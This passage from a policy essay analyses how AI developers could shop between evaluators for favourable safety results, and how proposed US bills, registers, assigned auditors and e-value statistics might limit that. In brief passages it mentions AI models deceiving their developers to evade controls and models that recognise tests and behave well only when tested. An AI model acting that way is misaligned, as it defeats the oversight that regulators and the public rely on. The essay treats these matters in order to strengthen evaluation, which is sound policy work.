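The developer must describe and justify its redactions, and the Under Secretary can review any that officials consider too broad. Violations, such as withholding a report, can cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

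If an IVO reports that a developer's safeguards against cyberattacks are inadequate and the developer switches to a more lenient IVO, the regulator still has the first report and the public has a redacted copy. The new IVO can demand the full version under its right to the developer's records. This achieves much of what the EU's rules on refusals do for medical devices.

The developer has to publish the original report but not the IVO's opinion of the changes, so an honest repair gets less publicity than a failure. A developer that had fixed the fault could still choose to publish the opinion, and would have a strong reason to.

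### Gaps in the July text

The bill doesn't specify when a developer may replace its IVO, and this matters most before a report is finished. If an IVO starts raising serious objections in the fifth month and the developer ends its contract, the bill expressly requires the IVO to report its findings so far in only two cases. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and it must tell the regulator within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable report no longer holds. A serious but less urgent problem in a first assessment could therefore go unreported. Companies that dismissed their auditors shortly before the end of the financial year had a similar opportunity to keep problems unreported. The Under Secretary could close this gap, because the bill allows any further rules reasonably necessary to oversee IVOs.

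Some failures would be reported to the regulator but not to the public. If an IVO withdraws its approval between regular reports, it must send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer. But the duty to publish covers only the regular reports, and under the bill, material sent to the regulator is exempt from freedom of information requests. Customers could rely on an outdated pass for up to seven months, until the developer publishes the next regular report. State attorneys general could learn of the problem sooner, since they can opt in to receive both kinds of report.

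A developer could also have an unlicensed evaluator run a practice assessment before its IVO examines a model. For each new model, the developer must publish information about every catastrophic risk assessment it carried out under its own framework, including the results. That would reveal some practice assessments, but the developer could try to describe others as ordinary research outside the framework. The bill also forbids developers from knowingly giving a false impression in these reports, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

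A failed test also wouldn't count as a critical safety incident, which developers must report within 72 hours. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but not in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. This exception is sensible, since developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid such evaluations, but it means incident reports can't serve as a record of failed attempts.

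The definition of a "substantial modification" is also narrow. It covers significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, and leaves the detailed criteria to the Under Secretary. A new or substantially modified model needs a new public report, but a developer that retrained a model to remove a fault might argue that the retrained model is neither. The public would then have no new results to show whether the developer had repaired the fault or only made a narrow fix.

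### What would keep an IVO strict

The bill deters IVOs from being lenient mainly by putting their licences at risk. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. An IVO that was lenient with one client could therefore lose all its clients. But the regulator would first have to discover the leniency, and the catastrophes that would expose it are rare enough that a lenient IVO might keep its licence for years.

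Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs to evaluate carefully. The bill protects them from claims over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and requires victims to prove the misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. This protection may persuade more organisations to become IVOs, but it also reduces the legal risk of carelessly granting a pass.

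The bill requires a separate annual audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, and forbids making the auditor's pay depend on the result. Its section on IVOs contains no such ban and leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. Those regulations will probably ban result-based pay for IVOs too, since an IVO must show its independence from the industry to get a licence. An IVO paid a fixed fee would still have a reason to keep the client.

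The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments may be more useful. The Under Secretary can order them at any time, including to reproduce an earlier finding or check a repair, and the text doesn't require the developer's usual IVO to do them. A regulator that ordered reruns of passes as well as failures could catch some false passes that developers wouldn't recheck themselves.

To stop a release, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk and issue an emergency order; an unfavourable report wouldn't be enough. A developer would therefore have less to gain from shopping for evaluations than if it needed a pass to sell its model. By default, an order would also cover any version the developer makes by modifying the model's weights, so small changes wouldn't help it escape one.

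### Three bills in December

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. On 2 December, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

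| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models or developers? | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What power does the government have over releases? | It can block dangerous models | It must approve advanced models before release | It can block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
| Are there binding federal safety standards? | No | Approval required | Yes, set by the government |
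| Can states keep stronger laws? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row differs from the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on outside audits of catastrophic risk. If a state can demand a separate audit, a developer has another evaluator to satisfy, and that audit might reveal a hidden failure.

Approval under the MONITOR Act would matter far more to a developer than a good report under the FRONTIER Act, because the developer couldn't release its model without approval. If developers could switch IVOs until one supported their application, they would be more tempted to do so than any company is under the July FRONTIER text. A licensing law that uses private evaluators therefore has more need of strict rules on who picks the evaluator and what happens after a rejection.

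The SAFE AI Act draft would remove that temptation by having the government do the testing. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Because the evaluators would be there throughout development, they could see early versions fail, and the developer would struggle to present its fifth version as its first. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" in her office's statement on the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

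The drawback is that the draft would be slow to take effect. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The July FRONTIER Act would have been about as slow. It gave the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one got its licence. Until then, developers would keep choosing evaluators under whatever contracts they could negotiate.

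### What the developers propose

Anthropic has pitched Congress a draft bill under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a blog post about Politico's reporting. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind, such as the release of a biological weapon, would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

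The FRONTIER Act also has a 72-hour rule, but the 72 hours start when the IVO decides that there is an imminent risk. Under Anthropic's wording, they start when the assessment is complete, so a developer might prevent them from starting by ending the assessment early. The FRONTIER Act's rule wouldn't reveal less urgent failures.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson described the draft's contents as sensible policies the company had promoted since June.

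Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the industry, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a federal agency. With pooled funding, no single developer would pay for its own evaluation, though the largest contributors could still influence the standards. A federal agency wouldn't need the developers' money, but it would answer to politicians.

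### One government reviewer

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. A single compulsory reviewer, like the FDA, would also stop developers from shopping between evaluators.

A developer can still make repeated attempts with a single reviewer. If the reviewer judged every submission afresh, an unsafe model would get another chance of a false pass each time. But a reviewer that keeps a record would know that an unchanged model had already failed twice, and could demand stronger evidence the third time. That advantage disappears if the staff who remember the failures leave, or if the agency is too small to do more than a quick test of each release. The Institute for Security and Technology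 warns that a required review is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, and ABC News describes the centre as tiny.

Political pressure is harder to deal with. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A developer that can't choose its evaluator may still be able to appeal to the evaluator's superiors. The White House might want a favoured company's model released before a Chinese rival's, which would produce false passes, or it might hold up the model of a company it dislikes, which would produce false fails.

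Even occasional favours could make approval much less reliable. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a model approved after a single attempt has a 5.3% chance of being unsafe. If the government approves a random 10% of all models whatever their results, that chance rises to 13.7%, compared with 9.0% if every developer can hide one failure and try again. Counting attempts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the favoured models would pass the first time.

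The July FRONTIER Act offers some protection against political misuse of emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce must give written reasons for a final order, and Congress receives every order. The developer can request a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice and makes the final decision. The sponsors' summary mentions no duty to give reasons when the Secretary receives an IVO's warning about a model and decides not to act, so the public might never learn that a developer had been treated too leniently.

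## Rules that would limit shopping, and their costs

Governments could limit shopping without doing all the testing themselves. The argument that shopping makes a pass misleading has four premises: results vary for reasons unrelated to safety, another attempt costs less than a pass is worth, earlier failures don't count against later attempts, and people who rely on a pass can't correct for undisclosed failures. Each remedy in the table targets at least one of these premises.

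| Remedy | Premise it attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A register of attempts | Failures don't count, and readers can't correct for them | Developers may avoid voluntary tests |
| Assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund | Results vary, because some evaluators are more lenient | Evaluators may lack the right expertise |
| An oversight body for evaluators | Results vary, for the same reason | It needs scarce experts |
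| A stricter standard at each attempt | Results vary by chance | Tests take longer |
| Waiting periods and fees | Another attempt is cheap | Safe models face delays |
| Fresh test items and coarse feedback | Results can improve when safety doesn't | New items are expensive, and developers get less help with repairs |
| Disclosure to a regulator only | Failures don't count | The public has to trust the regulator |

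### A register of attempts

A register of tests would let the next evaluator see how often a model had failed, and a public one would let customers see it too. Evaluators would have to make each entry before testing began, or a developer could press them to leave out the attempts that went badly. The entry would name the model version, the test and the result needed to pass. The evaluator would later add the result or explain why there wasn't one, so the register would still show a test that ended early.

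Medical researchers already have a register of this kind. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers state in advance which outcome, such as deaths or strokes, will decide whether a treatment worked. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, some from before researchers began registering such trials and some from after. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded all of them.

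| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The fall may have happened because registration kept researchers from picking their main outcome after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the main outcome, almost half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%.

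The comparison doesn't prove that registration caused the fall, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim it did. The sample is small, and other things changed at about the same time. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out that the fall came from comparing treatments with tougher alternatives, because the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed.

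The study is also better evidence about picking a result within a trial than about hiding whole trials. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers nearly always publish them, whatever the result. A register of AI evaluations that only counted attempts would not show whether a developer had picked a result within an attempt, so each entry also needs the planned test and the pass mark.

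No register can count the versions that a developer tests privately before it submits one.

### Taking away the choice of evaluator

The best evidence on assigning evaluators comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay a private auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

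- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover a proper audit. Other plants paid about 24,000 rupees, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

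Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while repeat readings showed that 59% were. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

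Six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group count for less, although Duflo and colleagues had reason to think those plants' readings were genuine. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest evaluations of AI models might likewise change developers' behaviour only where a bad result has serious consequences.

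Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The parts also depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, even with the repeat readings. Without the repeat readings, a plant could have bribed its assigned auditor, or the auditor could have kept the higher fee and invented the numbers. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, because the pollution auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But all the plants under the new rules got the bonus at the same time, so something else may have caused the jump.

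We therefore shouldn't expect random assignment alone to produce the same results for AI. Repeat measurements would also be harder, because two careful AI evaluators may disagree about what counts as a failure, whereas two engineers with the same instruments should get similar pollution readings. An evaluator chosen at random may not know enough biology to judge a bioweapons test. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where they need time to learn a client's affairs.

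A developer would also have to stay with the evaluator it was first assigned. If a quarter of evaluators are lenient and the developer is randomly reassigned after each failure, it has a 68% chance of getting a lenient one within four attempts.

Assigning evaluators works best when testing is compulsory. A plant in Gujarat that refused an audit risked losing its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year, some of them because they had closed or no longer qualified. An AI developer in a voluntary system could decline an evaluator it expected to be strict.

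### Overseeing the evaluators

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the non-profit body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw accreditation from a careless or lenient evaluator. Evaluators would also have to disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying evaluators that make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

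Common standards would reduce the differences between evaluators that developers can exploit, and the threat of losing accreditation would give evaluators a reason to resist pressure. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors could already lose their certificates for false reports and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common because hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. An oversight body for AI would need enough access to models to repeat a random sample of evaluators' tests, including tests that models had passed.

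Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 to oversee auditors, but Newton and colleagues still found that companies shopped for opinions on their internal controls between 2005 and 2011. Oversight may have made shopping rarer, but it didn't end the practice. In AI, an overseer would also have to compete with evaluators and developers for the few people who can judge evaluations.

### A stricter standard at each attempt

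A regulator that allows ten attempts can keep an unsafe model's overall chance of passing to at most 5% by limiting the risk of a false pass to 0.5% on each attempt. This holds whether or not the attempts are independent.

Reducing the risk of a false pass requires a longer test. In the earlier audit with a 5% limit on failures, cutting that risk from 5% to 0.5% raises the number of tasks a model must complete without a failure from 59 to 104. A model that fails only one task in a thousand would pass the longer test 90% of the time and the shorter one 94% of the time.

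A stricter standard also makes shopping less profitable. When the chance of a false pass is 0.5% instead of 5%, another attempt is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.5% of the value of a pass. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) analyses drug approval in a similar way, with a regulator that sets a threshold for the evidence and companies that then decide whether a trial is worth paying for.

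A regulator could keep the total risk of a lucky pass within 5% without capping attempts. It could allow a 2.5% risk on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and keep halving the risk for each later attempt. The first attempt would require 72 tasks without a failure, and the tenth would require 194. A developer with a safe model could keep trying, but passing by luck would become harder with each attempt.

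This works only if the evaluator knows how many attempts came before. If a developer goes to five evaluators and each believes it is the only one, each applies a full 5% error budget, and the overall risk of a false pass can reach 25%.

### Combining the evidence from several attempts

Dividing the budget ignores the evidence from earlier attempts, which e-values can use. An e-value is a nonnegative number that measures the evidence against a claim, such as "this model fails at least 5% of its tasks". If the claim is true, the e-value is at most 1 on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. Similarly, an evaluator who starts with $1 and bets against the claim at odds that are fair or worse has at most a 5% chance of ending up with $20.

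*Hypothesis testing with e-values* explains how to combine such results. The evaluator multiplies the e-values from successive attempts, and the product is a valid e-value for the same claim. If the model is unsafe, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many times the developer tries. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) showed that e-values exist for a very wide range of testing problems and generally keep this guarantee when earlier results determine whether anyone runs another test.

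Suppose an evaluator wants evidence that a model fails fewer than 5% of its tasks, and expects a good model to fail about 1%. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start at 1.
2. For each task the model completes, multiply by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. A good model is slightly more likely than a bad one to complete a task.
3. For each task it fails, multiply by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
4. Check the total at the end of each attempt, and pass the model if it has reached 20.

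The table shows three attempts by the same model, each with 100 new tasks.

| Attempt | Failures | E-value for this attempt | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 61.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 11.9 | 61.5 |

The model passes on its third attempt, having failed five of 300 tasks. It doesn't pass on the second because the four early failures still count against it. If the developer had hidden the first attempt, the evaluator would have seen only the second attempt's result, 61.8, and passed the model then. The guarantee holds only if every attempt enters the total, so *Hypothesis testing with e-values* forbids participants to discard a disappointing result.

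This flexibility makes the test somewhat longer. A model with no failures needs 73 tasks to reach a total of 20, compared with 59 tasks in the ordinary test. A badly chosen e-value can also be too harsh. If the evaluator expected a good model never to fail, one failure would reduce the total to zero permanently. To prevent this, the evaluator can replace each attempt's e-value E with (1 + E)/2, so that no attempt can reduce the total by more than half. The evaluator must choose this rule before seeing the results.

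Different users can also set different thresholds for the same evidence. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* describes a hypothetical case in which several countries test a vaccine one after another and add their results to a shared total. Some launch the vaccine when the total passes 20, while others wait for 100 and save the cost of their own trial. AI regulators could accept a total of 20 when a failure would be minor and require 1,000 when it could help someone build a weapon.

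Multiplying works only while the claim stays the same. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that the claim is rarely identical from one medical study to the next, because the patients or the outcomes differ. The same problem arises when a developer changes an AI model. "Version 2 fails at least 5% of its tasks" is a new claim, and version 1's results don't settle it. Restarting the multiplication from 1 is fair to a developer that has made a repair, but it also lets a developer that has changed almost nothing discard its earlier results.

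A regulator could deal with this by combining e-values with the error budget. The first version would need an e-value of at least 40, the second 80, the third 160 and so on. The risk that any unsafe version passes would stay below 5%, however many versions the developer submitted. In the example, each doubling means a model must complete about 17 more tasks without a failure, which would be easy for a model that had really been repaired.

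These methods suit tests with countable results and nearly independent tasks. They are of little use for a red-teaming report that describes three worrying conversations. They also can't correct for a model that recognises every test and behaves well only when tested.

### Slower attempts and less useful feedback

A waiting period after each failure would mainly delay unsafe models. In the running example, safe models pass 90% of attempts and unsafe ones pass 5%. If attempts are independent and every failure brings a one-month wait, a safe model is delayed about three days on average and an unsafe one 19 months. Still, one safe model in ten would be delayed at least a month, and a developer that fixed its model in a week would wait as long as one that did nothing. The delay could make people less safe if the new model would have replaced a worse one.

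Fees would have to be very high to have the same effect. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false pass and a pass is worth $1 billion, an attempt would have to cost more than $50 million to deter shopping, which might shut out smaller developers.

*Retake Opportunities, Pass Probabilities, and Preparation for Exams* (Bertola, 2024) studies a similar problem in Italian universities. A 1938 law limited students to one retake a year, but universities have set their own rules since 1989, and some now hold eight or more exam sessions a year. In Bertola's model, allowing more attempts generally leads students to prepare less and makes a pass a less reliable sign of competence. If students can study between attempts, they benefit from trying early in case they get lucky. A cost per attempt encourages preparation, because well-prepared students need fewer attempts. With ten attempts available,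 a student with a 20% chance of passing each time would make about 4.5 attempts on average, and one with a 50% chance would make about two. These results are theoretical and don't come from exam records.

Early attempts are more useful in AI than in Bertola's exams because they leave developers time to fix problems. An evaluator could keep that benefit by offering early tests that can't lead to a pass, and applying waiting periods and fees only to tests that can.

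Regulators could also reduce the value of a pass when the evidence is weak. Chugg and colleagues consider a regulator that decides how widely a company may market its drug based on the outcome of a trial. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives a rule that caps the company's profit at C/(2√p), where C is the cost of the trial and p is the probability of getting data at least as extreme if the drug doesn't work. For a $10 million trial, a p of 0.05 would allow a profit of $22 million, and a p of 0.0001 would allow $500 million. A company with a placebo would on average only recover its costs, so it would have nothing to gain from the trial.

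An AI regulator could imitate this by allowing a small release first and a wider one as evidence accumulated. That makes sense for faults that do more harm as more people use the model, but much less for help with biological weapons, where a single user could be enough to cause serious harm.

Fresh test items and coarse feedback make it harder for a developer to pass without making its model safer. But giving only a verdict, or hiding small improvements in scores as the Ladder does, makes it harder for honest developers to fix their models. It seems better to explain each failure fully and test the fix on both old and new items. The evaluator then needs new items for every attempt, and experts may have to write them for subjects such as biology.

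### What it costs to disclose failures

While testing is voluntary, publishing every failure could lead developers to skip it. Suppose developers have 500 unsafe models and release any model that passes or is never tested. With five hidden attempts per model, 113 of the unsafe models would be released. If disclosure limited developers to one attempt per model, only 25 would be. But if more than about 19% of developers responded by skipping the test, more than 113 would be released. A legal duty to test would remove the risk of developers skipping it.

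Evaluators could try giving bad marks to developers that disclose little. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that if an assessor instead makes a best guess about a secretive developer, any developer doing worse than people think should stay silent. But if the assessor assumes the worst, the developer can tell its staff and others that the score is ill-informed. AI Lab Watch, a site that scored AI companies on safety, rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little, which made the site less credible to some people at Google DeepMind.

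Buck also points out that developers have more to lose by sharing information when outsiders can easily compare them. A public table of failures would pressure the worst developers but might also lead all of them to show evaluators less.

Disclosure would also put more pressure on evaluators. If every failure were reported in the news, developers would have more reason to avoid evaluators that fail models, and an evaluator that needed access might call a bad result "inconclusive" or stop the test before reaching one. A commenter on Buck's post compared AI assessors' position to that of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that stayed quiet about Enron's accounts because Enron was too big a client to lose. Buck agreed the tension was concerning but said Redwood didn't depend much on official relationships with developers. A register could discourage such evasion by listing inconclusive and unfinished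 tests alongside failures, and retesting models that passed would make leniency riskier.

A register entry can leave out dangerous details, such as the prompts that got past a model's safeguards, and give only the date, the version, the general subject and the result. Even the subject could help an attacker if the model is already in use, so the register might omit it until the developer has fixed the fault. For full reports, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the complete text to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

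### Sharing failures in confidence

Developers would probably object less if only a regulator learned of their failures. But customers would benefit only if the regulator acted on what it knew, or told them which passes had come on the first attempt.

Evaluators could achieve much the same without a regulator by sharing a confidential register of rejections, much as European rules let the bodies that certify medical devices learn of each other's refusals. The next evaluator would then know about earlier rejections and could apply the right share of the error budget.

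In the running example, this would keep most of the benefit. With up to ten hidden attempts, a model that passes has a 28.6% chance of being unsafe. If evaluators share their records and keep the total risk of a false pass at 5%, the chance falls to about 4.8%, provided that nearly all safe models still pass within ten attempts. Customers wouldn't need to see the failures, because the evaluators would already have accounted for them.

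For a group of evaluators to share a register of verdicts, their contracts would have to let them share results, which many confidential contracts presumably don't. Customers or regulators would also have to reject passes from evaluators outside the group, or developers would go to those evaluators instead. An evaluator who knows that a respected colleague failed a model may look harder for faults, or may copy the verdict without much checking. To keep the second opinion independent, the register could reveal earlier verdicts only after the new evaluator had recorded its own findings. The evaluator could then apply the stricter standard.

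Secrecy would still protect evaluators if all of them were too lenient. If they all feared losing access, their shared record might contain only passes, and no outsider would know. Publishing yearly industry totals, such as 40 attempts and 12 failures, would help outsiders notice if the failures suddenly stopped. But there are so few frontier developers that people might guess which ones had failed.
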